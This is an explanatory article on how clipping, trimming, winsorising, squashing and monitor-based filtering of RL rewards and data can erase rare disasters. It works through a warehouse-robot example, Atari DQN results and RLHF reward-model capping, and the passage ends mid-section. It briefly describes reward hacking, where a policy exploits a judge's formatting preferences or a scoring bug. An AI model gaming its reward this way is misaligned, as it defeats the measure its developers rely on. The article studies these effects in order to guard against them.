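# Clipping and trimming rewards, losses and flagged data: what happens to rare high-stakes cases

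## What clipping, winsorising and trimming do to a distribution with a rare disaster in it

Clipping, winsorising and trimming limit how far a few extreme values can move a calculation. Clipping replaces any value beyond a fixed limit with the limit itself. Winsorising, named after the biostatistician Charles P. Winsor, is clipping at limits that come from the data, such as the 1st and 99th percentiles. Trimming deletes the most extreme values. The statistician John Tukey proposed winsorised and trimmed averages in 1962 for data with outliers (Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico, 2025, *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*).

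Machine-learning engineers now apply the same operations to the rewards, error signals and examples from which a model learns. This is reasonable because a value far from all the others is often a mistake. But it may also be a rare high-stakes case, meaning a genuine event that seldom happens but does great harm when it does. The two can look identical in a column of numbers, so an operation that removes mistakes can also remove these cases.

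### Some vocabulary from reinforcement learning

Many of the cases below come from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trying things and receiving a numerical score, called the reward. The policy is the program being trained, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from start to final reward. In chatbots and similar systems, the policy is the language model, and *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses the two terms interchangeably. An episode in these systems is often a prompt and the model's reply.

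After a batch of episodes, the training algorithm subtracts a baseline, commonly the batch's average reward, from each reward to get the advantage. A positive advantage makes the actions in that episode more likely and a negative one makes them less likely, with the size of the change proportional to the advantage. Engineers subtract a baseline to make the updates less noisy. *ARCA* (2026) notes that this leaves the average direction of the updates unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the action being judged.

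The reward is usually a proxy, because nobody can write down exactly what people want from a reply. Developers instead use an automatic check or a second model that scores the output. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes how a policy can exploit flaws in this proxy. For instance, a judge model may give a wrong answer a high score because of its formatting, and training then reinforces the formatting while true performance collapses. This is called reward hacking, and it is one reason to distrust very high rewards as well as very low ones.

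### Ten disasters in 10,000 episodes

Suppose a warehouse robot can follow one of two policies. Under the risky policy, it drives fast. Over 10,000 episodes, it earns +1 in 9,990 and hits someone in the other 10, earning −1,000 each time. Under the safe policy, it drives slowly and earns 0.5 in every episode. The risky policy's total reward is 9,990 − 10,000 = −10, so its mean reward is −0.001. The safe policy is better by about half a point per episode.

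Clipping to the interval from $a$ to $b$ replaces each reward $x$ with

$$\mathrm{clip}(x) = \min(\max(x, a),\, b).$$

With limits of −1 and 1, each collision becomes −1, and the risky policy's mean rises to (9,990 − 10)/10,000 = 0.998, well above the safe policy's. The severity of a collision no longer affects the result, because the mean is 0.998 whether the true reward for hitting someone is −1 or −1,000,000. Frequency still has a small effect. The safe policy has the higher mean true reward once collisions happen in more than about one episode in 2,000, but with clipped rewards they would have to happen in more than one in four for it to come out ahead.

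Winsorising uses the same formula, with $a$ and $b$ set to percentiles of the sample. The collisions make up 0.1% of the episodes, so the 1st percentile of the risky policy's rewards is +1. Winsorising 1% at each end therefore raises the rewards for all ten collisions to +1, and the mean becomes 1.

Trimming sorts the $n$ rewards from lowest, $x_{(1)}$, to highest, $x_{(n)}$, throws away $k$ at each end and averages the rest:

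$$\bar{x}_{k} = \frac{1}{n-2k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{n-k} x_{(i)}.$$

Trimming 1% from each end ($k = 100$) removes the ten collisions and 90 ordinary deliveries from the bottom and 100 from the top, and the mean of the remaining 9,800 is again 1. Removing only six episodes from each end is enough to lift the mean to 0.599 and reverse the ranking. If the robot hit 100 people in 10,000 episodes, the 1% trimmed mean would still be 1, and it would start to fall only at the 101st collision. With 105 collisions it would be 0.489, while the true mean would be about −9.5.

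Squashing is a gentler method that passes every reward through a smooth function that compresses large magnitudes, for example the signed square root, $\mathrm{sign}(x)\sqrt{|x|}$. A collision becomes about −31.6, which is still much worse than anything else in the data, but the risky policy still averages 0.967 on this scale and the safe one 0.707. Severity still affects the averages, but less than it should. The safe policy would rank higher only if the collision penalty exceeded about 85,000 points, whereas on true rewards 500 is enough.

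Unlike the other operations, filtering can remove an episode for reasons other than its reward. A monitor, a model or rule for detecting misconduct or faults, gives each episode a score $m$, and the pipeline keeps only those with $m$ below some threshold. If the monitor flags all ten collisions and the pipeline drops them, the mean of the remaining episodes is 1, compared with 0.599 if the monitor catches only six. So if the pipeline does nothing with flagged episodes except delete them, a more accurate monitor makes the risky policy look better.

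| Operation on the rewards | Risky policy | Safe policy | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.001 | 0.5 | Safe |
| Clipping to [−1, 1] | 0.998 | 0.5 | Risky |
| Winsorising 1% at each end | 1 | 0.5 | Risky |
| Trimming 1% at each end | 1 | 0.5 | Risky |
| Signed square root | 0.967 | 0.707 | Risky |
| Dropping all ten flagged episodes | 1 | 0.5 | Risky |

### Measuring the bad tail directly

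The bad tail of a distribution is the rare, extreme end with the worst outcomes. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, summarises this tail. At level $\alpha$, it is the average outcome over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. For the risky policy at 1%, the worst 100 episodes are the ten collisions and 90 ordinary deliveries, so CVaR is (−10,000 + 90)/100 = −99.1. For the safe policy it is 0.5.

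The exact definition takes some care. For a smooth distribution, CVaR equals the average of all outcomes at or below the $\alpha$-quantile, the form that *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives for reinforcement learning. The robot's rewards are not smooth. They come in two lumps, and the 1% quantile is +1, so "all outcomes at or below the quantile" is every episode and the shortcut returns the plain mean of −0.001. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, give a version that works for any distribution. Writing $x_\alpha$ for the quantile,

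$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[X\,\mathbf{1}_{\{X \le x_\alpha\}}\big] + x_\alpha\big(\alpha - P[X \le x_\alpha]\big)\Big).$$

The second term subtracts the part of the lump that falls outside the worst 1%. The formula gives (−0.001 + 1 × (0.01 − 1))/0.01 = −99.1, which is the correct value.

Value at risk, an older measure, is the 1% quantile of the rewards, which is +1 for the risky policy. One of the faults Acerbi and Tasche list is that it ignores how severe the damage is. Winsorising at 1% uses the same quantile as its lower limit, so it also ignores how far rewards fall below that point. Calculating CVaR after clipping does not recover the lost information. On rewards clipped to [−1, 1], the risky policy's CVaR is 0.8, which is better than the safe policy's 0.5. Engineers can also train a policy to maximise CVaR, but they need the raw rewards for that too.

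### Why practitioners limit extremes anyway

The plain mean is also unreliable when the data contain rare large values. In the robot example, the standard deviation of the risky policy's rewards is about 31.6, so the average of 10,000 episodes has a typical error of 0.32, when the gap that matters is 0.5. Reducing the typical error to 0.05 would take about 400,000 episodes. Clipping to [−1, 1] cuts the standard deviation by a factor of 500, but it introduces a bias of about one point, which more data will not reduce.

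A rare collision disrupts policy updates more than it disrupts averages. In a batch of 100 episodes with one collision, the mean raw reward is −9.01, so the collision gets an advantage of −990.99 and each of the 99 uneventful deliveries gets +10.01. In a batch without a collision, every advantage is zero. Training on raw rewards therefore produces long stretches with no signal, then one enormous step that can wreck a policy that was otherwise learning well. With clipped rewards, the collision's advantage is −1.98 and each delivery's is +0.02.

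Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, ask how large an error one must allow for when estimating the mean to be right with probability $1-\delta$. If one knows only that the variance is finite, the allowance for the plain mean grows like $\sqrt{1/\delta}$. Better estimators reduce this to $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)}$, up to a constant. For 99.9% confidence, those factors are 31.6 and 2.8.

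One of the better estimators is the median of means: split the data into blocks, average each block, and take the median of the averages. With 25 blocks of 400 episodes, at most ten blocks can contain a collision, so at least 15 have an average of 1 and the estimate is 1. The actual error is 1.001, which is consistent with the theorem's guarantee of an error of at most about 3.2 with probability above 95%. That bound is correct but too loose to rank two policies that are half a point apart. The trimmed mean has similar guarantees, which Oliveira and colleagues obtain by trimming a share of the sample that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. A pipeline that always cuts 1% keeps that share fixed, so its estimate for the risky policy would still be 1 after a billion episodes.

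A single corrupted value can move the plain mean by any amount, which makes the mean "useless under adversarial contamination", as *Improved Concentration for Mean Estimators via Shrinkage* (2025) puts it. The usual measure of resistance to such errors is the breakdown point, the largest fraction of a sample that can be replaced with arbitrary values without moving the estimate arbitrarily far. Davies and Gather (2005) trace the idea to Frank Hampel's work of 1968. The textbook chapter *Robust estimators* shows that the breakdown point is 0 for the mean and approaches one half for the median. For the 1% trimmed mean it is 1%.

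The property that protects an estimate from bad data also limits how much it can respond to a real disaster. If the estimate stays bounded whatever values 1% of the data take, it also stays bounded however severe the real events in that 1% are. No estimator with a high breakdown point can therefore reflect the full size of a rare harm.

Trimming still has a decent practical record. Oliveira and colleagues cite a 1977 comparison by Stephen Stigler on real datasets, in which cutting 10% from each end was often among the very best methods. A later analysis was less favourable but still found good performance. Limits on rewards also guard against reward hacking. For example, a policy that has found a bug in the scoring might earn nothing in 9,990 episodes and +1,000 in each of ten. Its raw mean would be 1, twice that of the safe policy, but clipping rewards at +1 would reduce it to 0.001.

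Even without clipping, a sample can miss a rare disaster. The chance that a batch of 100 episodes contains no collision is $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%. The robot's designers would need about 3,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Lugosi and Mendelson use the possibility of missing a rare value to prove a limit on how accurately any method can estimate a mean. They take two distributions that differ only in the sign of a rare value. When that value doesn't appear, samples from the two are identical, so no method can tell them apart. In their construction this happens with probability at least $2\delta$, so any method must miss the true mean of at least one of the distributions by a set margin with probability at least $\delta$.

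Safety tests of language models have the same problem. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) notes that an event of probability $p$ appears on average $Np$ times in $N$ samples, so direct testing gives the least data on the most severe behaviour, which is also the rarest. Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day, according to Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Clipping and filtering add to the problem by shrinking or removing the disaster in the minority of batches where it does appear.

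### The same numbers with a broken sensor

Suppose instead that the robot never hit anybody. In ten episodes, a collision sensor short-circuited and wrote −1,000 into the log, although the robot had made its delivery as usual. The risky policy's real mean is then 1. Trimming, winsorising and filtering all give the correct answer, while the untouched mean of −0.001 would lead the designers to scrap the better policy.

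Peter Huber's contamination model, from 1964, is the standard way to write this down. The observed data follow a mixture

$$F = (1-\varepsilon)\,F_0 + \varepsilon H,$$

where $F_0$ is the distribution one wants to learn about, $H$ is an arbitrary distribution of errors and $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of the data that is contaminated. In lecture notes on the model, Loh shows that the sample mean can be biased by any amount, because it picks up $\varepsilon$ times the mean of $H$ and nothing restrains $H$.

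Both stories about the robot fit the formula. In the sensor story, $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, $F_0$ always gives +1, and $H$ always gives −1,000. In the disaster story, $\varepsilon$ is zero and $F_0$ is the whole distribution, collisions included. The mixture $F$ is the same in both. More data will not help tell the stories apart, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of $F$. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, states the general result that no estimator is guaranteed to converge on the truth when the contaminated fraction stays constant.

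Robust methods avoid this problem by assuming how much of the data is false. For contaminated data, Oliveira and colleagues prove a guarantee that uses a trimming count of $k = \lfloor \varepsilon n \rfloor + \lceil \log(4/\alpha) \rceil$, where $\varepsilon$ is the contaminated fraction and $1-\alpha$ is the desired confidence. For the robot, with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 95% confidence, this means trimming 15 episodes from each end. But someone has to supply $\varepsilon$, which the paper lists as a drawback. Choosing it amounts to declaring how many of the ten readings are false, and the risky policy is better than the safe one only if at least six are.

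Keeping the extremes is not always the cautious choice. Suppose the ten readings are either all genuine or all faults. Trimming genuine disasters loses 0.501 points per episode, because the designers pick the wrong policy, and believing in false ones loses 0.5. On those figures, trimming gives a better expected score whenever faults are even slightly more likely than disasters. The better choice depends on how severe the disasters are, which is the information that limits remove. If a collision lost 10,000 points instead of 1,000, a 5% chance that the readings were genuine would be enough to favour the safe policy.

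Standard outlier tests can't distinguish the two scenarios, because they too measure only distance from the bulk of the data. *What are outliers in the data?*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, describes a common rule that sets fences around the middle half of the sample and classes any point beyond the outer fence as extreme. All ten readings lie far beyond that fence in both scenarios. The handbook advises finding out why such points appeared, and whether similar values are likely to appear again, before considering whether to remove them.

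### Lost severity, lost cases and lost review

Limiting extremes can destroy information in three places, and a given pipeline may suffer from one of these losses without the others.

Clipping typically removes information about severity before it reaches the learner. The ten collisions are still in the data and still count as bad, but each scores only −1. If dropping a parcel also scores −1, the training algorithm will treat a collision and a dropped parcel as equally bad. Squashing also removes information about severity, but less of it.

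Trimming and filtering can remove a rare disaster before it reaches the learner. A removed collision produces no update, so nothing in training lowers its probability. Winsorising can be worse because it keeps the episode in the data with a false label, so the robot trains on every collision as if it were a successful delivery.

Finally, the people who review safety may never see the case. Clipping and deletion differ greatly here. Statisticians call data censored when the record shows that a value lay beyond some limit, and truncated when such values are missing and uncounted. An insurer whose policies pay out at most a fixed sum has censored records, because a claim at the maximum shows that the damage was at least that large. A log of clipped rewards is also censored, and a reviewer who sorts it by reward will find the ten collisions at the bottom, though perhaps among hundreds of dropped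 parcels. A log of trimmed or filtered episodes is truncated, so the reviewer will find 9,800 or 9,990 perfect deliveries and no sign that anything else happened.

This last loss is also the easiest to avoid. Engineers can clip the rewards the learner receives and still log the raw values, or drop a flagged episode from training and keep the recording. Keeping these records matters because the evidence that distinguishes a collision from a short circuit is in video, sensor traces or transcripts, not in the rewards. One person can watch ten recordings in an afternoon.

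## Clipping rewards in game-playing and robot agents

Clipping every reward to the range from −1 to 1 became standard practice with DQN (deep Q-network), a program DeepMind researchers built to play Atari 2600 video games. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced DQN and covers seven games, and a 2015 version in *Nature* made it famous. An Atari agent's natural reward is the change in the game's score. The 2013 version replaced every gain with +1 and every loss with −1, and the 2015 version clipped rewards to [−1, 1]. The two rules give the same result when scores are whole numbers.

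### Why DQN needed small rewards

DQN's neural network takes the screen image as input and estimates, for each possible action, how much reward will follow. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor $\gamma$ (typically 0.99) per step. After each action, the training algorithm compares the estimate with a target,

$$Y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward that just arrived and $Q(s', a')$ is the network's estimate for action $a'$ in the next situation $s'$. It then adjusts the network to bring the estimate closer to $Y$, and a larger error produces a larger adjustment.

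Atari scores vary widely between games. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) gives the highest possible score as 10 in Surround and 89 million in Video Pinball. DeepMind wanted to use the same settings for every game, including the learning rate, which sets how far the network moves in response to an error. With raw rewards, a rate that suits one game is far too high or too low for another. The problem is worse in deep networks. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) points out that updates to the lower layers grow with the square of the targets, so doubling the rewards quadruples those updates. Clipping the rewards addressed the problem with one line of code. The 2013 paper warned that clipping might hurt performance, because the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones.

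### From the sum of rewards to their frequency

If every nonzero reward is at least 1 in size, the sum of the clipped rewards is the number of gains minus the number of losses. An agent that maximises this sum learns to collect rewards often, regardless of their size. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the resulting policy can be sensible under the clipped reward but qualitatively wrong under the true one.

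Bowling is the usual example of how clipping changes which strategy is best. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) considers a single throw, rewarded by the number of pins hit. After clipping, every policy that hits at least one pin is optimal. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) argues that in the full game, the best strategy under clipping is to knock pins down one by one, because a perfect run of strikes gives a single reward of 300, which clipping turns into 1. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) describes the rewards as partially observable under clipping, because a 1 and a 1,000 look the same to the agent even when they come from very different states of the game.

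These authors mostly discuss gains, but the same logic applies to losses, such as the warehouse robot's collisions and dropped parcels. Clipping can even reverse which outcome scores worse. If the robot must either drop two parcels, at −1 each, or hit one person, at −1,000, clipping leaves the total for the parcels at −2 but changes the total for the collision to −1, so training favours the collision.

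Atari games are a poor test for this failure. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) observes that collecting many rewards regardless of size happens to suit the design of many Atari games. In most of them, the main disaster is losing a life, which the agent can learn to avoid without a large negative reward. Pohlen and colleagues explain that most researchers end the training episode when a life is lost, which makes the agent risk-averse because no further reward can follow. Clipping doesn't affect that signal, so good Atari scores are weak evidence that clipping is safe in tasks where the reward value is the only sign of a disaster.

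### Fifty-seven games with and without clipping

In 2016, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues tested how much reward clipping mattered on 57 Atari games. They trained three versions of Double DQN, a refinement of DQN: one with clipped rewards, one with raw rewards, and one with raw rewards plus Pop-Art, their own rescaling method. The last two also dropped DQN's separate limit on prediction errors.

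The researchers first measured the gradient norm, the overall size of the signal that changes the network, and took its median over training for each game. With raw rewards, the medians for 95% of the games spanned more than six orders of magnitude. Clipping reduced that range to almost four orders of magnitude, and Pop-Art reduced it to less than two, with medians from roughly 1 to 20.

Replacing clipping with Pop-Art also changed how the agent played. In Ms. Pac-Man, according to the paper, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost is worth between 100 and 1,600. The clipped agent treated them alike, while the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored 4,964 points, compared with 2,711 for the clipped agent. In Centipede, the score rose from 5,409 with clipping to 49,066 with Pop-Art.

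In Time Pilot, however, the clipped agent scored 8,339 and the Pop-Art agent 4,870. The Pop-Art agent quickly shot the valuable mothership and moved on to the next level, while the clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved. The clipped agent's strategy was safer and earned more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute part of this to the discount factor, which limited both agents to rewards within the next dozen or so seconds. Correct reward sizes help less when an agent considers only the near future.

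Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. On scores normalised against human and random play, the median difference was only +0.4%, but a few very large gains, like the one in Centipede, raised the mean to +34%.

In a later comparison using a different learning algorithm, *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) found that clipping did significantly better than Pop-Art across Atari as a whole, although Pop-Art again did better on games such as Centipede. They suggest that clipping may also affect exploration and how much risk the agent takes. On 28 simulated control tasks, an agent with Pop-Art and several other adaptive parts did much better than one with the usual Atari settings. This isn't evidence against clipping, because the rewards in those tasks already lie between 0 and 1, where clipping has no effect.

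### How Pop-Art works

The name stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". The method keeps a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the targets. The network's last layer computes a normalised estimate $w \cdot z(x) + b$, where $z(x)$ is the output of the layers below, and the actual estimate is

$$f(x) = \sigma\,(w \cdot z(x) + b) + \mu.$$

When a new target $Y$ arrives, the algorithm takes three steps:

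1. It updates the running statistics with a step size $\beta$: $\mu_{\text{new}} = (1-\beta)\mu + \beta Y$, $\nu_{\text{new}} = (1-\beta)\nu + \beta Y^2$ and $\sigma_{\text{new}}^2 = \nu_{\text{new}} - \mu_{\text{new}}^2$.
2. It corrects the last layer, setting $w_{\text{new}} = (\sigma/\sigma_{\text{new}})\,w$ and $b_{\text{new}} = (\sigma b + \mu - \mu_{\text{new}})/\sigma_{\text{new}}$. Substituting these into the formula for $f$ shows that every estimate stays exactly where it was.
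3. It normalises the target to $(Y - \mu_{\text{new}})/\sigma_{\text{new}}$ and trains the network towards that value.

The statistics change before the network does, so a huge target enlarges $\sigma$ before it can cause a huge update. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that the normalised target lies within $\pm\sqrt{(1-\beta)/\beta}$ whatever the data. With $\beta = 10^{-4}$, the limit is about 100.

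Unlike clipping, this preserves the size of the target. Suppose every earlier target was 1 and $\beta = 10^{-4}$. A first target of −1,000 and a first target of −1,000,000 both normalise to about −100, so the error at the network's last layer is about the same. But $\sigma$ rises to about 10 in the first case and about 10,000 in the second. The formula for $f$ multiplies by $\sigma$, so the same change in the last layer moves the actual estimate about a thousand times further in the second case.

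The paper also tests rare extremes. A small network receives the binary form of a random whole number from 0 to 1,023 and must output that number. Once every 1,000 samples, the input is 65,535 instead. Ordinary gradient descent did best with a small learning rate, which protected it from the jumps, but it learned almost nothing between them. Rescaling the targets without Pop-Art's second step allowed a rate ten times higher, but each extreme target then disturbed the outputs for ordinary numbers. Full Pop-Art used the higher rate without this damage. Its best setting was $\beta = 10^{-0.5}$, at which no normalised target can exceed about 1.5. The benefit was better learning on the ordinary numbers, which does not mean that the network predicted the rare one well.

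### Squashing values, and why chance matters

Pohlen and colleagues, also at DeepMind, kept the raw rewards and compressed the value estimates with the function

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\big(\sqrt{|x|+1} - 1\big) + \varepsilon x, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.01.$$

The network learns squashed values. To form a target, the algorithm unsquashes the network's estimate for the next step, adds the reward, and squashes the total. With this method and some recorded human play, the agent beat the average human on 40 of 42 games. It scored 211 in Bowling, against 161 for the average human. Replacing squashing with Pop-Art made the agent significantly worse, perhaps because the recorded games contained very large rewards from the start, before Pop-Art's statistics had adapted. *Agent57* (2020), a leading Atari agent, later used the same kind of transformation.

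Pohlen and colleagues prove that squashing leaves the best policy unchanged when the environment is deterministic. Castro notes that the Atari console is deterministic by design. The proof does not cover environments with chance outcomes, and they warn in their appendix that the learned values there may differ from the squashed true values. This can happen because the algorithm squashes each outcome first, and the network then learns the average of the squashed outcomes.

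The warehouse robot, which hits someone in 10 of 10,000 fast episodes, shows how large the error can be. A delivery becomes $h(1) \approx 0.424$ and a collision becomes $h(-1{,}000) \approx -40.64$. The average is

$$0.999 \times 0.4242 - 0.001 \times 40.64 \approx 0.383.$$

Undoing the squashing gives the risky policy a value of $h^{-1}(0.383) \approx 0.89$. The safe policy always earns 0.5, so its value is still 0.5 after squashing and unsquashing. The risky policy therefore still scores higher, although its true mean is −0.001. The penalty for a collision would have to be about 9,700 points before the safe policy scored higher, compared with 500 on true rewards. Without the small linear term, it would have to be about 36,000.

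Squashing makes an agent too cautious about rare large gains and too willing to risk rare large losses. *General non-linear Bellman equations* (van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which an agent chooses between a certain value of 1 and a probability $p$ of $2/p$. The gamble is worth twice as much on average, but under the paper's squashing function, $(v+1)^{\gamma} - 1$, the agent chooses the certain value when $p$ is small. With an exponent of one half and $p = 1\%$, the gamble scores 0.13 and the certain value 0.41. The function is symmetric about zero, so the preference reverses for losses, and the agent would accept a 1% chance of losing 200 to avoid a certain loss of 1.

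### Large and small rewards in the same task

Pop-Art and squashing both handle differences in reward size better between games than within one. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (Dann and Thangarajah, 2021) describes a game called Ponglantis, which starts as Pong and, once the player has scored 10 points, switches to Atlantis, where rewards are about 1,000 times larger. The Pop-Art agent never got far beyond the Pong phase, probably because the first large rewards made $\sigma$ so big that the signal from Pong almost vanished. An agent with squashing made some progress in Atlantis. In a second game, where each point scored doubles the later rewards, both agents essentially failed. A raw disaster penalty could do similar harm by drowning out the small rewards from which the robot learns to deliver parcels.

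Dann and Thangarajah's solution, Spectral DQN, splits each reward into several parts that lie between −1 and 1 and have weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. For example, 6.5 becomes (1, 1, 0.875), because 1 + 2 + 4 × 0.875 = 6.5. The network learns a separate value for each part, and the weighted sum of these values is the full value. Twenty-one parts are enough for rewards of more than a million. On six ordinary Atari games, the method comfortably beat both alternatives in three games and lost to one of them in one game.

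For the robot, the first part is DQN's clipped reward, with a mean of 0.998. A collision, with its reward of −1,000, also activates nine other parts, which together add −0.999 to the mean and bring it to the correct −0.001. Averaging the parts separately introduces no bias, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. But the network still has to learn those nine parts from only ten collisions.

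### When rescaling keeps the ranking

An affine rescaling subtracts a constant from every reward and divides by a positive one. It cannot change which policy has the higher mean, as long as both policies get the same constants and episodes have the same length. If the designers subtract the risky policy's mean of −0.001 and divide by its standard deviation of 31.6, the risky policy averages 0 and the safe one 0.016. The safe policy still has the higher mean, and the gap looks small only because one new unit equals 31.6 old ones. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves that scaling or shifting all the original rewards also makes no difference to ordinary policy-gradient learning if the algorithm normalises the returns. A shift can also speed up learning. *Return-based Scaling* describes an Atari game with large negative rewards at every step, where a network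 whose estimates started near zero could take 500 million frames to get the average value right.

Many current agents recompute the normalisation constants for each batch. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, lists this as a common trick for advantages and adds that it changes the exact direction of the updates. It can also erase the difference between a severe failure and a minor one. In a batch of 99 deliveries at +1 and one collision at −1,000, the collision's normalised advantage is −9.95. If the one failure is instead a dropped parcel at −1, its advantage is also −9.95, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the penalty. Pop-Art stores the scale and multiplies it back in, but per-batch normalisation discards it after each update.

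*Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), which describes an agent that plans tasks on mobile phones, warns that dividing each reward component by its own standard deviation changes the components' relative weights and can change which attempts rank highest. The agent's designers therefore use one shared scale and set a minimum for it so that tiny differences in efficiency aren't magnified.

The robot example confirms the warning. The reward can be split into a delivery part, worth 1 when driving fast and 0.5 when driving slowly, and a collision part, worth −1,001 when the robot crashes. Over 10,000 episodes of each policy, the standard deviations of the two parts are 0.25 and about 22.4. After each part is divided by its standard deviation, the risky, fast policy has a mean reward of 3.96 and the safe, slow one has 2, so the risky policy wins even without clipping.

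*Scaling Empowered Agents* (October 2026) compares schedules for normalising rewards. The choice of schedule made little difference in continuous control tasks, but normalising throughout training significantly hurt what the agent learned in the survival game Craftax-Classic.

*Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains language agents that receive a small reward at each turn, and caps those rewards to keep them comparable with the final one. The cap took effect on only 0.4–5.2% of turns, and on three kinds of task the resulting rewards correlated at 0.91 to 0.99 with those from an uncapped variant. In three training runs, clipping removed slightly more credit than it added. The cap therefore probably seldom alters ordinary training, but it could still affect rare cases, since even 0.4% is four times the rate at which the robot hits people. The researchers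 also wrote a version that carries the cut-off remainder forward to later turns, so that long episodes still receive the full amount, but they did not use it in their reported runs.

### Capping a speed penalty

In a recent robotics study, clipping a penalty clearly helped. Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, trained simulated machines to reach a position and stay there. Their reward had a term for position and, in some runs, a penalty equal to a weight $\beta$ times the squared speed. They then capped the squared speed at 4 and left the rest of the reward unchanged. The table gives results for the Pendubot, a two-link pendulum with a motor on only one joint, and for a seven-joint Franka arm, with $\beta = 1$ in the runs that had a penalty.

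| Task | Speed penalty | Time held in position (s) | Size of worst return target | Critic's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendubot | None | 6.87 | 910 | 320 |
| Pendubot | Uncapped | 0.018 | 3,010,000 | 26,500,000 |
| Pendubot | Capped | 5.72 | 1,150 | 1,040 |
| Franka arm | None | 14.58 | 69 | 0.5 |
| Franka arm | Uncapped | 0.008 | 1,910 | 1,090 |
| Franka arm | Capped | 9.46 | 187 | 149 |

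The critic is a network that predicts future reward, and its predictions serve as the baseline for the advantages. It learns by reducing its squared error, so one prediction that is off by 1,000 adds as much to the loss as a million that are off by 1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the cap works by reducing the leverage of rare high-speed samples. The table uses one random seed per setting, but the cap also restored much of the lost performance in sweeps over five seeds.

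Those samples were a nuisance here because speed did no harm in itself. The machines performed best with no speed penalty, and they still learned to brake because overshooting the target reduces later position reward. On a real arm working near people, the penalty may be meant to prevent exactly these rare high-speed movements. The energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed, as does the uncapped penalty. The capped penalty stops growing at 2 radians per second, so a joint turning at 20 radians per second receives a penalty of 4 per step instead of 400.

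Above the cap, moving faster can even reduce the total penalty. Turning a joint through a given angle might take ten steps at 2 radians per second or one step at 20. The slow movement's total penalty is 40 with or without the cap, while the cap lowers the fast movement's from 400 to 4.

Another experiment in the study shows that a speed penalty can be necessary when nothing else in the reward discourages movement. The researchers rewarded the Franka arm only for the position and orientation of its hand, which leaves the other joints some freedom to move. The arm reached the target but kept moving, and stayed within the speed limit in 9% of time steps, compared with 76% when the reward specified all the joints. Adding an uncapped penalty with a weight of 0.001 raised the 9% to 78% and let the arm hold its position for about 15 seconds. Where speed is dangerous, a small uncapped penalty has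 an advantage over a capped one because the penalty for moving at 20 radians per second is still 100 times the penalty for moving at 2.

The study's measures would not detect a dangerous movement on the way to the target. An attempt succeeds if the arm is both in position and slow enough at any moment, and the time held counts only its longest uninterrupted stay. A policy that swings the arm violently and then stops it at the target would score well on both. Anyone who caps a speed penalty on a real robot should therefore also log its peak speed in every episode.

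## Capping reward-model scores when training language models

An Atari game supplies its own score, but a chatbot's score usually comes from a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a reply and returns a number. It learns from human comparisons, in which annotators see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the chance that people prefer reply $y_1$ to reply $y_0$ is

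$$\sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring reply is preferred, and a lead of 5 points means a 99.3% chance. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to the score of every reply to a prompt would leave them unchanged.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to earn high scores. Most pipelines subtract a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Many also cap or squash the scores, mainly to limit the high scores where reward hacking shows up. Several popular methods also flatten the low end of the scale, where harmful replies should score.

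### Why the highest scores are the least reliable

Suppose people would prefer one reply to a reference answer 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) calculate that training on raw scores with a KL penalty of weight 1 multiplies the odds of the second reply relative to the first by about 10. A person would see little difference between the two replies, and a reward model is unlikely to rank them reliably.

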